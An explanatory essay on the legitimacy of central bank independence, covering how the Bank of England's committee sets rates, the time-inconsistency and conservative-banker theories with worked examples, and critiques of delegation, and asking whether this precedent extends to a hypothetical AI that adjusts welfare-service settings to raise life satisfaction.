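# Central bank independence as a precedent for delegating fast policy adjustment to AI

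## How a committee sets interest rates, and what an AI in its place would do

Central bank independence means that a country's central bank sets interest rates without taking orders from the government. Typically, an elected legislature defines the bank's purpose in law and leaves the decisions to a monetary policy committee, a group of appointed officials who vote on the rate several times a year. The votes of these unelected officials affect people's mortgage payments and how easily they find work, and a government that dislikes a decision usually has to accept it.

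Economists, lawyers and politicians have long argued over whether this arrangement has legitimacy, meaning a right to rule and not just the power to rule or a record of good results. If a legislature can properly delegate interest rates to a committee, perhaps it could also delegate other policy settings to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that keeps adjusting them to raise people's measured wellbeing. Whether the precedent extends that far depends on what a legislature gives up, and what it keeps, when it delegates interest rates.

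### The policy rate and its delays

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets to influence borrowing, spending and prices. Britain's policy rate is called Bank Rate. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy*, it is the interest the Bank pays on money that commercial banks and other eligible firms leave with it overnight.

A commercial bank that can earn 4% overnight at the central bank, at no risk, has little reason to lend to anyone else for less. So when the policy rate rises, lenders charge more for mortgages and business loans. On a £200,000 mortgage, a rise of a quarter of a percentage point costs the borrower about £500 a year if the lender passes all of it on. Households with less left over buy less, and firms delay investments such as a new van or a second shop. Businesses facing weaker demand find it harder to raise their prices. They also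 hire fewer people, which weakens workers' bargaining position, and slower wage growth holds down costs. A rate cut has the opposite effects. Part of the effect comes through the exchange rate, as Debelle noted in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a speech he gave as deputy governor of Australia's central bank. A higher British rate tends to draw in foreign savers, who must buy pounds, and a stronger pound makes imports cheaper.

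Rate changes take effect slowly. Borrowers on fixed-rate mortgages pay the same until their deal ends, firms finish the projects they have begun, and many pay settlements come round once a year. The Bank of England estimates that a change takes around 18 to 24 months to have its full effect. According to the Bank's *The formulation of monetary policy at the BoE*, spending responds first and inflation can take up to a further year to follow, so a rate change can do very little about current inflation and has to aim at inflation a year or more ahead. A committee therefore has to vote on the basis of a forecast. By the time anyone could judge whether a particular vote was right, the members have voted many more times and other shocks have hit the economy, so nobody can isolate the effect of one decision from the inflation figures alone.

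### One decision, from briefing to questioning

The Bank of England's decision of November 2026 shows how the procedure works. A conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices for months, and the committee had been split over how to respond. In July its members voted 6–3 to hold the rate (Bank of England, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%*, 2026). In September three members again voted for a rise and lost (Ingham, *Inflation peak could be lower if energy prices hold, says Bailey*, 2026).

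The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee* lists the committee's nine members: the governor, three deputy governors, the Bank's chief economist and four external members, whom the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister) appoints directly. HM Treasury's *Candidate Brief* (2024), the finance ministry's guide for external applicants, gives terms of eight years for the governor, five for the deputies and three for the external members, who can serve at most two terms. The governor picks the chief economist. External members must have relevant knowledge or experience, and the law excludes government ministers, paid civil servants in government departments and members of the Bank's own board. Before they start work, new external members normally answer questions from the Treasury Committee, the members of Parliament (MPs) who scrutinise the Bank. The Chancellor also decides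 whether to reappoint them. Rachel Reeves gave Megan Greene a second term, to July 2029, according to the Bank of England's *Megan Greene reappointed as external member of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2025).

Normally in the week before the committee sets policy, the Bank's staff brief the members on the latest data, and its regional agents report what businesses have told them. The members then meet three times. They discuss the economy at the first meeting, debate what to do at the second, some days later, and vote at the third, usually on a Wednesday. A Treasury official attends and may speak but not vote. Economic models help the members forecast, though HM Treasury stresses to candidates that forecasting involves "a great deal of judgment" and is not a mechanical exercise.

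At the final meeting the governor proposes the policy that he thinks most members will support. Each member has one vote, the governor breaks a tie, and anyone in the minority states what they would have preferred. The Bank of England's *MPC external communications code* notes that the law requires a vote of all the members present, so the governor cannot decide alone.

On 4 November 2026 the committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%, the first rise in three years. Catherine Mann, who dissented, wanted 4.25%. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives the members' reasons. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September, against a target of 2%, and they expected it to climb to around 5% by the middle of 2027. They could not control the price of oil, but they were concerned that more expensive energy would push up other prices and wages. They acknowledged that the evidence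 for this was limited so far. Since July, however, energy prices had risen further and the economy had proved stronger than expected. A stronger economy makes it easier for firms to pass on costs and for workers to bargain for more pay. Higher borrowing costs take time to reduce inflation, so waiting for clearer evidence would have meant acting late.

The Bank announced the decision at noon the next day and published the minutes with it. The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the minutes to record how the members voted. It originally allowed six weeks for publication, a delay the Bank has since eliminated. In November 2025 the Bank also published the members' individual views for the first time, according to Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision*. Full transcripts follow after eight years. The Bank also has a practical reason to be open. *Inside the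 MPC*, its guide for lay readers, explains that keeping inflation low is much easier if the public trusts the people who set the policy and knows how they work.

Three weeks later, on 25 November, the Treasury Committee questioned the governor, Andrew Bailey. By then oil was about 10% cheaper, and gas 4% cheaper, than when the Bank published the forecast behind the vote. Bailey told the MPs that inflation would peak lower than forecast if those prices held, but that they were too unpredictable to rely on. He also said that at the energy prices of early November, a further rise would have been more likely than not. The MPs could question him on all of this but had no power to change the rate.

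### What the legislature hands over

Delegation means handing a decision to another body while keeping the right to take it back. The delegate receives a mandate, which sets its goal and the limits within which it must act. In Britain, Parliament could end the Bank of England's independence with an ordinary law, but doing so could be difficult in practice. In *What Has Central Bank Independence Ever Done for Us?* (2020), a speech he gave as the Bank's chief economist, Haldane recalled the view of Nigel Lawson, a former Chancellor, that merely announcing such a plan would damage market confidence so much that any government would be reluctant to try. Politicians do still reopen the terms of the delegation, and in September 2026 MPs began an inquiry with the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). Financial News' *Bank of England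 tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reports that the Bank defended the essentials of the framework in its written evidence, but accepted that the choice of framework belongs to ministers and Parliament.

Insulation means protecting the delegate from day-to-day political control, for example by fixed terms and limits on dismissal. In Debelle's account, the main worry was that governments would be tempted to overstimulate the economy before an election. Economists also point to time inconsistency, the problem that nobody believes a promise that is best to make today but will be tempting to break later. The fixed terms, the bar on ministers and the Treasury official's lack of a vote all insulate the committee. Insulation also constrains the officials, whose code forbids them to comment on government policy unless it directly affects the committee's objectives. Haldane pointed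 out that no country makes its central bank absolutely independent, and in Britain the Treasury can direct the Bank in exceptional circumstances.

How much a legislature has delegated depends above all on whether the delegate may choose its own goals. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, drew the distinction that most later writers use. A bank with goal independence chooses the goals of monetary policy, and could decide, for instance, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to reach its goals, whoever set them. Their example of a bank with instrument independence alone was New Zealand's central bank, because a contract with the government set its goals and left the method to the bank. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind of independence.

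The Bank of England is close to the New Zealand model. Its legal objective is to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. The government decides what "stable" means, currently 2% inflation, and restates the mandate every year. The Bank told MPs that this is unusually frequent, and that in many countries the central bank sets the inflation target alone or jointly with the government, with a review perhaps every five years.

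The European Central Bank (ECB) has much more freedom over its goal. A treaty makes price stability its primary objective but lets the ECB decide what inflation rate meets it, which is why Haldane called the bank "target-independent". No member state can change the arrangement alone. Members of its executive board serve a single eight-year term, according to the OECD's *Central banks' governance and operations*, a comparison of central bank laws.

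The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, falls between the two. Congress has given it several goals, chiefly stable prices and maximum employment, without ranking them. The Federal Reserve chose its own inflation target of 2%. When the goals conflict, its officials decide how much unemployment to risk to lower inflation, which is a choice among the ends Congress set. The head of the Federal Reserve serves a four-year term and needs the Senate's approval.

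Researchers have tried to measure such differences on a single scale. In the legal index that Haldane used, the euro countries score 0.86, the United Kingdom 0.70 and the United States 0.48, and a score of 0.4 or more counts as independent. Debelle and Fischer observed that most such indices rate a bank as more independent the more narrowly its legal mandate focuses on protecting the value of the currency. Some of the Federal Reserve's low score may therefore reflect its second goal, employment, more than vulnerability to political pressure.

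Central bank independence was still unusual in the 1980s, but by the end of the century, on Haldane's figures, between 80 and 90% of the world's central banks had operational independence. Governments wanted to avoid a repeat of the high inflation of the 1970s, and they envied the independent German Bundesbank's record of stable prices. New Zealand passed its reform in 1989, and by 1994 Debelle and Fischer could add Chile, France, Mexico and Venezuela to the list. They described the Bank of England as "explicitly subservient to the Treasury"; it gained control of interest rates in 1997. Lastra (2025) recounts in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis* that the Maastricht Treaty also made independence a condition of joining Europe's monetary union, and that the International Monetary Fund often made it a condition of its loans, so it became a kind of test for countries that wanted a reputation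 for sound money.

### A hypothetical AI with a mandate of its own

Suppose a legislature passes a similar law for a different purpose. It tells an AI system, here called a wellbeing-optimizing AI, to raise average life satisfaction, which is people's own rating of their lives, usually from 0 to 10, averaged over the population. Within a fixed budget, the system may make daily changes to the amount and form of help jobseekers get, the dates on which benefits are paid, and the opening hours of public clinics. It may not change taxes, the size of benefits or who qualifies for them.

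On an ordinary day, the AI might move a town's benefit payments from Friday to Monday because people there run short at the start of the week. It might keep a clinic open until eight in the evening and pay for the extra hours by closing another on a quiet morning. It might have an adviser call people who have been out of work for six months every week instead of every fortnight. A minister or a local manager could make any of these modest changes today, but could hardly do so every day and in every town.

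The system would have much in common with a rate-setting committee. In both cases, elected politicians set the goal in a law that they can repeal. The delegate chooses the means, so it has what Debelle and Fischer call instrument independence but not goal independence. It makes repeated small adjustments, guided by statistics and forecasts of each adjustment's effects, and the results affect people who never voted for it.

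| | Monetary policy committee | Wellbeing-optimizing AI (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hold inflation at a set level, such as 2% | Raise average life satisfaction, with no level at which to stop |
| Source of the measure | Prices in shops and on bills | People's answers to a survey question |
| Means | Mainly one interest rate for the whole country | Many settings across three services, which can vary from town to town |
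| Budget | No public services to ration | A fixed sum, so more of one service means less of another |
| Timing | Scheduled meetings, weeks apart | Every day |
| Decision-maker | Several named people with fixed terms | A software system |
| Disagreement | Members can outvote one another, and the minutes record it | None, unless its designers build in an equivalent |
| Questioning | Members appear before legislators in person | The law would have to say who answers for the system |

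The delays would also differ. A clinic that stays open late helps a patient the same evening, while a change in job-search support might take months to show up in how people rate their lives. It might never show up clearly, because so many other things affect those ratings.

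## The case for independence: promises that politicians cannot keep

Voters can remove a government that lets inflation get out of control, but not a monetary policy committee. The best-known argument for accepting this, which comes from economic theory, is that even a competent government that wants exactly what its citizens want may serve them better by giving up control of interest rates.

### Good intentions and broken promises

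In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained time inconsistency with the example of a flood plain. Suppose that building houses there and protecting them would cost more than building somewhere safer. The government therefore announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they can foresee that once families live on the plain, the government's best choice will be to protect them, and that it will do so. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government has made the best available choice at each step, but the country is worse off than if the government had been unable to help.

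Patents raise the same difficulty. Once somebody has invented a new product, the public gains most if any firm may copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, there would soon be fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott thought few people would seriously recommend cancelling patents, yet economists commonly gave the equivalent advice on inflation, which was to do whatever looked best at the time.

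With inflation, the early commitments are wage agreements. Firms and workers settle pay for the coming year according to how fast they expect prices to rise. If prices rise faster than expected, firms earn more for what they sell while paying the same wages, so they hire more people. A government that cares about jobs will be tempted to push prices up by keeping interest rates low. Workers expect this and ask for higher pay in advance. Prices then rise as they feared, and employment doesn't increase.

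### The inflation bias in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, developed this example into a model in which people form their expectations by working out what the policymaker will want to do. A simple version needs only two equations:

loss = ½ × inflation² + ½ × w × (output − k)²

output = inflation − expected inflation + shock

The loss measures how dissatisfied society is with the state of the economy. Inflation is in per cent, and output is in per cent above or below its normal level, which is its level when inflation matches people's expectations and no shock occurs. The number k is how far above normal society would like output to be, and w is how much society minds missing that level relative to how much it minds inflation. Shocks are unpredictable events, such as an oil shortage. For simplicity, the policymaker sets inflation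 directly, without the delays of real monetary policy.

Barro and Gordon argue that a policymaker can reasonably want output above normal, because income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some people from working and so keep normal output below what would be best for society as a whole.

Suppose that w is 0.5 and k is 4, and leave shocks aside for now. If the policymaker promises zero inflation, everyone believes it and the policymaker keeps the promise, output is normal and the loss is 4. But once people have fixed their expectations, each extra point of inflation buys an extra point of output. The policymaker gains by raising inflation until

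inflation = w × (k − output)

because at that point the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit from a little more output. Here that means inflation of 1.33% and output 1.33% above normal. The loss falls to 2.67, so breaking the promise benefits the same people it misled.

People who can do this calculation will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.33%, the policymaker will choose 1.78%, and they will be wrong again. Only a forecast of 2% comes true. At that rate output is back to normal, and the policymaker has no reason to go higher or lower, since 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2. Society ends up with 2% inflation, no extra output and a loss of 6. If people could have trusted a promise of zero inflation, the loss would have been 4. Economists call the unwanted 2% the inflation bias.

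A policymaker who decided to be honest at this stage would make matters worse. If people expect 2% inflation and it is zero, output falls to 2% below normal and the loss rises to 9.

The bias equals w × k, so it grows with the policymaker's concern for output. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, shows that policymakers who care a great deal about unemployment end up with higher inflation without lower unemployment. It also credits this line of research with explaining why inflation stayed high in the 1970s while governments kept promising to reduce it, and with shaping later central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

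The calculation depends on k being above zero. A policymaker who was content with normal output would have no reason to surprise anyone, and the bias would vanish. This limits the argument, though later work has found that broken promises do harm in other ways. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a central bank can bring down a temporary rise in inflation with less lost output if people believe it will keep inflation low afterwards. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, studies the problem in a much more detailed model of the kind economists now use, in which firms change their prices only from time to time. It finds a large loss of welfare when the central bank cannot commit, compared with a regime that holds it to an inflation target.

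Kydland and Prescott's own remedy was to bind governments to rules. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them, and slow to change. For example, Congress might pass monetary rules that took effect only after two years. But a simple rule cannot allow for events its designers did not foresee. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, gives the example of Milton Friedman, who wanted the US constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. He did not anticipate how much new ways of paying would change the demand for money, and Rogoff thinks Friedman's rule would have been a mistake. A country that wants both credible promises and room to respond to surprises needs something other than a fixed formula.

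### A central banker unlike the public

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society delegate monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to unemployment, than society does. Economists came to call such a person a "conservative central banker".

Suppose that society's w is still 0.5 but it appoints a banker whose w is 0.1. People know the banker's w, so they correctly expect inflation of 0.1 × 4, or 0.4%. Because the banker is less tempted to inflate, the inflation bias falls by four-fifths, and average output is no lower than before.

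The disadvantage appears when shocks occur. In this model, each point of shock moves output by 1 ÷ (1 + w) points, which is 0.67 with society's weight and 0.91 with the banker's. If an oil shortage would cut output by 3% with inflation unchanged, a policymaker with society's preferences would let inflation rise from 2% to 3%, and output would fall by 2%. The conservative banker would let inflation rise only from 0.4% to 0.67%, so output would fall by 2.7% and more people would lose their jobs.

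Society should therefore choose someone stricter than itself, but not someone who cares about inflation alone. Rogoff calls the ideal weight on inflation "large, but finite". How strict the banker should be depends on the shocks a country faces. In the example, the banker with a w of 0.1 serves society better than a policymaker with society's own preferences unless shocks typically exceed about 6.6% of output, which would make the economy extraordinarily unstable. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff's 1986 conference paper, describes a country that needs to reduce the real value of its debts to prepare for a war. A banker who cared only about inflation would refuse to help, and the refusal could do great harm.

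In this theory, society gets closer to what it wants by deliberately appointing a central banker whose preferences differ from its own. The arrangement causes friction even when it works. Once firms and workers have agreed on wages, Congress would sincerely prefer lower interest rates than the banker will allow, and may complain. Rogoff expects Congress to reappoint the banker anyway, because the public will then expect low inflation next time too. Complaints from politicians are therefore poor evidence of how well a central banker is doing, since both a good banker and one who is far too strict would provoke them.

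Where people act on forecasts of what a wellbeing-optimizing AI will do, Rogoff's result gives a reason to doubt that the AI should value things exactly as the public does.

### A contract instead of a temperament

The economist Carl Walsh showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) that society could remove the bias without the larger swings in output by tying the central banker's rewards to actual inflation.

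In the worked example, society would keep a policymaker who shares its w of 0.5 but impose a penalty of 2 units of loss for each point of inflation. The penalty equals w × k, so it cancels the benefit the policymaker would otherwise see in surprise inflation. Average inflation falls to zero. The policymaker still dislikes lost output as much as society does and softens shocks to the same extent.

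The figures below assume shocks with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so most shocks move output by less than 2% if inflation does not respond.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Change in output per point of shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker with society's preferences (w = 0.5) | 2% | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Rogoff's conservative banker (w = 0.1) | 0.4% | 0.91 | 4.92 |
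| Banker who cares only about inflation (w = 0) | 0% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Policymaker with society's preferences and Walsh's contract | 0% | 0.67 | 4.67 |

Walsh's contract gives the best result only if the banker weighs inflation against output as society does. Walsh warned in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995) that if the banker's preferences differ, a simple penalty on inflation no longer works and society needs a more complicated set of incentives. A legislature following Rogoff would look for someone with unusual preferences, while one following Walsh would look for someone with typical preferences and change what that person stands to gain, so either approach requires knowing a good deal about the candidate's preferences.

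Walsh thought New Zealand had the nearest real equivalent. Under its 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank signed a public agreement that defined price stability as inflation of 0 to 2% a year. The agreement listed the events that could excuse a miss, including a change in sales taxes, a natural disaster and a disease that killed much of the country's livestock. The governor alone was responsible for hitting the target and could be dismissed for missing it. The threat of dismissal can replace a financial penalty and is easier to write into law.

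Later economists compared the two designs. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that the right inflation target can also remove the bias, though it leaves inflation too variable unless a conservative banker pursues it. He preferred targets to contracts because they seemed much easier to introduce. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, showed that a conservative banker can be worth having even when a government can also use contracts and targets. In their model, wage-setters learn something about a coming shock before they agree wages, so the inflation bias keeps changing and a fixed contract with the central banker cannot fully offset it.

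Whichever design a legislature prefers, Walsh gave it a reason to set the bank's goal itself and grant only instrument independence. A conservative banker who could choose the bank's goals would reason as society did and prefer to answer to an even stricter rule. Walsh calculated that the banker would eventually give no weight to unemployment, however much the public cared about it. He thought this might explain why central bankers so often ask for mandates that cover only inflation.

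### Keeping the printing press away from ministers

The economic argument lost some of its appeal in the years of very low inflation after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2017, the economist Lawrence Summers told Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, that time inconsistency no longer mattered much when the main problem was too little inflation, and that independence in its existing form might no longer be justifiable. Tucker quoted this challenge in his 2018 lecture slides, *Unelected Power*.

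Tucker replied that politicians break other promises too. After 2008 the economy needed very low interest rates, which angered savers, who are likely to vote. If ministers had cut rates anyway, people would have suspected them of planning to inflate away the government's debts. Inflation has since returned, which weakens Summers's objection, but a defence of independence that works only when inflation is high would be fragile. Tucker also made an argument that does not depend on the level of inflation.

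He set it out in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020). Centuries ago, England's Parliament won the right to approve any extra tax the monarch wanted. Modern legislatures still control taxation, but a government that could print money could get around that control. It could pay its bills with new money and put off asking for taxes. It could also let inflation reduce the real value of its debts. If a government owes £100 billion in ordinary bonds and prices unexpectedly rise by 5%, bondholders lose nearly £5 billion in purchasing power and the government gains it, without any vote. Barro and Gordon had already described surprise inflation as a tax on people who hold the government's money and debt. They noted that a government could give up much of this power by issuing bonds whose payments rise with prices.

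Tucker concluded that "the last people who should hold the monetary power are the elected executive". On this view, central bank independence protects the separation of powers between the legislature, the executive and the courts. The central bank does not become a fourth branch of government, because the legislature can change or withdraw its mandate.

In the 19th century the gold standard did a similar job by tying the value of money to gold, and Britain left it only with Parliament's approval. Tucker believes a modern democracy would not tolerate the swings in jobs and output that came with it. He acknowledges that a committee of legislators could in principle control money instead. The separation of powers therefore explains why ministers should not control money, but only the argument about broken promises explains why members of Congress should not control it either.

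British practice fits his argument imperfectly, since ministers rather than Parliament set the Bank's inflation target. The argument is also specific to money. A minister who changes a clinic's opening hours within a fixed budget is not raising a tax, so a wellbeing-optimizing AI that made such decisions would not be defending the legislature.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Tucker does not think expertise alone justifies insulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. Likewise, an AI whose only advantage is better forecasting could give its forecasts to a minister. Insulation is justified only if politicians would also be tempted to abandon a policy the public wants them to keep.

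Tucker says even that is too broad, because nearly every part of government faces such temptations. A legislature that insulated every policy subject to them would have little left to decide. His book *Unelected Power* therefore sets several conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints.

Before politicians delegate a policy to an independent agency, the public must have debated it widely and broadly settled what it wants. Tucker thinks inflation meets this condition, since nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation, but environmental policy does not, because people disagree too deeply about its aims. For the same reason, he would not let an independent agency make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values. Critics of central banks doubt that setting interest rates avoids such choices.

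The legislature must also set an objective that outsiders can monitor, such as a stated rate of inflation. Tucker contrasts this with an order to maintain "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term", which leaves officials to decide what they have promised. In his words, "Ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all." If an agency has several goals, the law should rank them, as the Bank of England's mandate does but the Federal Reserve's does not. Money and Banking nevertheless considers that the Federal Reserve has interpreted its goals in a way that outsiders can check.

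Legislators need to understand the regime well enough to explain it to voters. In Tucker's account, the agency answers to the legislature for how it uses its powers, and legislators answer to the public for creating and keeping the agency. He expects that most legislators could explain why low and stable inflation is good. He doubts that they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, which is the inflation-adjusted rate that would keep the economy in balance. Most formulas for setting interest rates require an estimate of it. A law that prescribed such a formula would bind the central bank more tightly than an inflation target does, but the legislators who wrote it could not defend it or ask good questions about it.

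Finally, the officials must have a reason to keep to the mandate. Tucker thinks earlier theories failed to give one. Economists who recommended rules had assumed that someone would follow them, and those who preferred institutions had not said what would motivate the people inside. His answer, which draws on work by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, is esteem. Unlike a politician, who needs votes soon, a central banker with a secure job can care more about earning the respect of colleagues and the public by doing what the law requires. Failing publicly is painful, so Tucker wants a clear objective and regular questioning by legislators, which let people judge whether the banker deserves their respect.

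Esteem is a plausible motive, but Tucker says it requires a society that still honours public duty, at least among an official's peers, and officials who value that honour above popularity or their next job. They must also seek it from the right people, because a central banker who most wanted the approval of financial firms could drift from the mandate while feeling widely respected. So Tucker asks central bankers to speak often in the language of the public, and not just that of Wall Street.

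Some of his other requirements limit how much depends on any one person's character. He wants a committee to make decisions, with members who have equal votes and long terms that end in different years. He also wants an appointment process that prevents any single politician from filling the committee with allies. Britain's external members serve three-year terms, which are shorter than he has in mind.

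### Taking independence back

An obvious objection is that if a government cannot be trusted to keep inflation low, there is little reason to trust it to leave an independent central banker alone. Academic referees raised this point when Rogoff tried to publish his theory in the 1980s. As he recalls, they dismissed the independent central bank as a "superficial veil" that the government could remove whenever it liked.

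Rogoff's answer was that taking independence away is slow. In the United States, Congress can revoke the central bank's powers, but only after committee hearings, debates and votes. The delay is useful if it lasts longer than most wage agreements, because surprise inflation raises output only while people are tied to wages they agreed earlier. Workers who see a repeal coming will have time to ask for higher pay before the government controls interest rates, so the inflation will no longer surprise them.

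Walsh asked the same question about his contracts and answered it similarly. A government finds it harder to rewrite a law than to change a policy, particularly if changing the law requires a public announcement or more than a simple majority. In Britain, where Parliament can pass laws quickly, the deterrent may come more from the market reaction that Lawson feared.

These replies weaken the objection but do not fully answer it. Rogoff admitted in 1986 that he had assumed the delay without explaining it. His best suggestion was that surprise inflation harms some people, such as lenders, whose allies in the legislature would use every procedure to stall a repeal. If legislators all wanted the same thing, nobody would stall, and the protection would disappear. In 2021 he wrote that economists took the usefulness of such barriers for granted, and he credited independence with the largest role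 in the worldwide fall in inflation. However, the strength of the barriers still depends on each country's politics.

A government might also keep its word to protect its reputation, with no need for an independent bank. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) models this incentive. If people who have been deceived expect high inflation afterwards, a government that cares about the future has a reason not to deceive them. In Barro and Gordon's example, reputation removes only part of the inflation bias, and less of it when the government gives little weight to the future, as one facing an election might. Rogoff considered reputation too fragile to rely on, since it depends on the public sharing the right beliefs about what will follow a broken promise.

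Central bank independence can be useful even if the government can override it. Debelle and Fischer describe economist Susanne Lohmann's version of Rogoff's theory, in which the government can overrule the central banker but suffers a loss when it does. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. Society keeps most of the benefit of a strict banker in ordinary times and gets more help with jobs in a crisis. Tucker also accepts override powers, provided that the law states them explicitly and the government discloses any use of them to the legislature and the public. Disclosure embarrasses a government that wants more inflation. It also warns workers before they next negotiate their pay, so the government loses much of the surprise that made the override tempting.

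## The case against: interest rates as a political choice

Supporters of central bank independence treat low inflation as a goal that nearly everyone shares but politicians struggle to achieve. Critics reply that people who agree on the goal can still disagree about how fast to reach it, by what means and at whose expense.

Critics of central bank independence often raise several objections together, but the objections are separate and call for different remedies. Some critics object to how monetary policy distributes gains and losses, others to how much the law leaves officials to decide, or to how rarely legislatures review that delegation. Philosophers ask why knowing more about the economy should entitle anyone to govern it. The economist Milton Friedman, who also distrusted politicians, thought no small group should have so much discretion.

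### Who pays for lower inflation

Higher interest rates reduce inflation by leaving some people with less to spend and others without work. *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025) describes two resulting transfers. Borrowers pay more to banks, whose profits may rise. Income also moves from workers to business owners, because people who fear for their jobs settle for lower pay. A young couple with a large mortgage pay more each month, while an older couple who have paid off their house may contribute nothing to reducing inflation, however wealthy they are.

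The harm from raising interest rates also comes before the benefits. *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (Van ’t Klooster 2020) cites an estimate that raising the US policy rate by one percentage point cuts industrial production by 4.3% over two years. By the same estimate, prices do not respond in those two years but eventually end up 6% lower than they would have been. Economists dispute the size of these effects, but if the order is right, some people lose their jobs long before anyone benefits from lower prices.

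Central banks sometimes decide that keeping inflation at its target would do too much harm. When the pound fell after Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It chose to accept this, arguing that preventing it would have put 250,000 more people out of work. After German reunification, by contrast, the Bundesbank refused to let inflation rise, and a deep recession followed. Van 't Klooster counts both as political choices, by which he means moral choices on important and contested public issues.

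The distributional objection gained force after the 2008 financial crisis. With policy rates close to zero, central banks created money to buy bonds. This lowers long-term borrowing costs, but it also raises the prices of bonds and other assets, so people who already own them gain most. Van ’t Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, quotes an estimate that the Bank of England's purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of each household in the poorest tenth and about £350,000 in the richest tenth. Part of that gap exists because the poorest owned so little to begin with, since an equal percentage gain for everyone would also give the rich far more in pounds. The poorest might also have suffered most from the deeper recession the Bank was trying to prevent.

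Some purchases favoured particular companies. The ECB bought the bonds of oil and gas firms, car makers, the luxury group LVMH, the airline Ryanair and an Austrian gambling company. When a central bank buys a firm's bonds, that firm can borrow more cheaply than a competitor whose bonds the bank does not buy.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary rate changes. Van ’t Klooster accepts that they affect people in so many direct and indirect ways that no clear pattern of winners and losers emerges. Savers, including those of modest means, earn more when rates rise, and inflation hurts anyone whose wages lag behind prices. Morris's broader claim, that independent central banks favour capital over labour, therefore goes further than the evidence. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that rate decisions create losers, and that elected politicians normally decide who should lose from a public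 policy.

Critics also point to who makes the decisions. Van 't Klooster cites a study of 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000, which found that 95% of board members were men and 47% had never worked outside finance or the bureaucracy. Members from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to keep bank executives off the Federal Reserve's boards and have the president nominate every board member, subject to Senate approval. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who defends independence, partly agreed, according to *Financial Citizenship*, a book about the legitimacy of central banks. He called it "indefensible" that in 2008 a member of Goldman Sachs's board had chaired the New York Federal Reserve's board as a representative of the public interest.

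### Compensation, overrides and compulsory saving

A common reply is that fiscal policy can offset these effects. The central bank controls inflation, and the government uses taxes and public spending to compensate the people who lose. Tucker's conditions for delegation rule out big distributional choices by unelected officials, and he recommends that governments measure and soften the effects.

This works only up to a point. If the government fully compensated mortgage holders, they would keep spending and the rate rise would do less to reduce inflation, unless the money came from taxing other people who would then spend less. The reply also relies on governments to act. Van ’t Klooster describes how central bankers defended their bond purchases after 2008 by saying that governments had not spent enough to prevent a recession, while politicians blamed central banks for the side effects,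 and nobody took responsibility.

Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, argues against a strict ban on distributional choices by independent agencies, because countries would have to abolish central bank independence to comply with it. He thinks this would be as undesirable as leaving the distributional effects unchecked. He would keep independence and look for new institutional arrangements to manage the conflict between independence and distributional concerns.

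Morris would keep some independence but leave elected politicians in ultimate control. Australia has such an override power. If the government and the Reserve Bank of Australia cannot agree, ministers can impose their own policy, but they must accept responsibility for it and put both sides' explanations before Parliament. No government has done so, though threats to use the power have worked. In the late 1980s the treasurer, Paul Keating, used one to make the Reserve Bank raise interest rates faster, the opposite of what defenders of independence expect from a politician. In 1982 the treasurer, John Howard, used one to direct bank lending towards home buyers, which is much closer to what they fear. A 2023 government bill would have abolished the power, but the conservative opposition and the Greens resisted, and the power survived.

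Morris would go further and have the prime minister, the treasurer and the central bank's governor make the main decisions together. She would also give them other ways to fight inflation, such as compulsory saving, which John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1940. When inflation was high, people would have to put part of their income into accounts that they could not withdraw from until inflation fell. Richer people would save more and the poorest would be exempt. Spending would fall, as it does after a rate rise, but households would keep the money instead of paying it to banks. The government would also offer a minimum-wage job to anyone who could not find other work.

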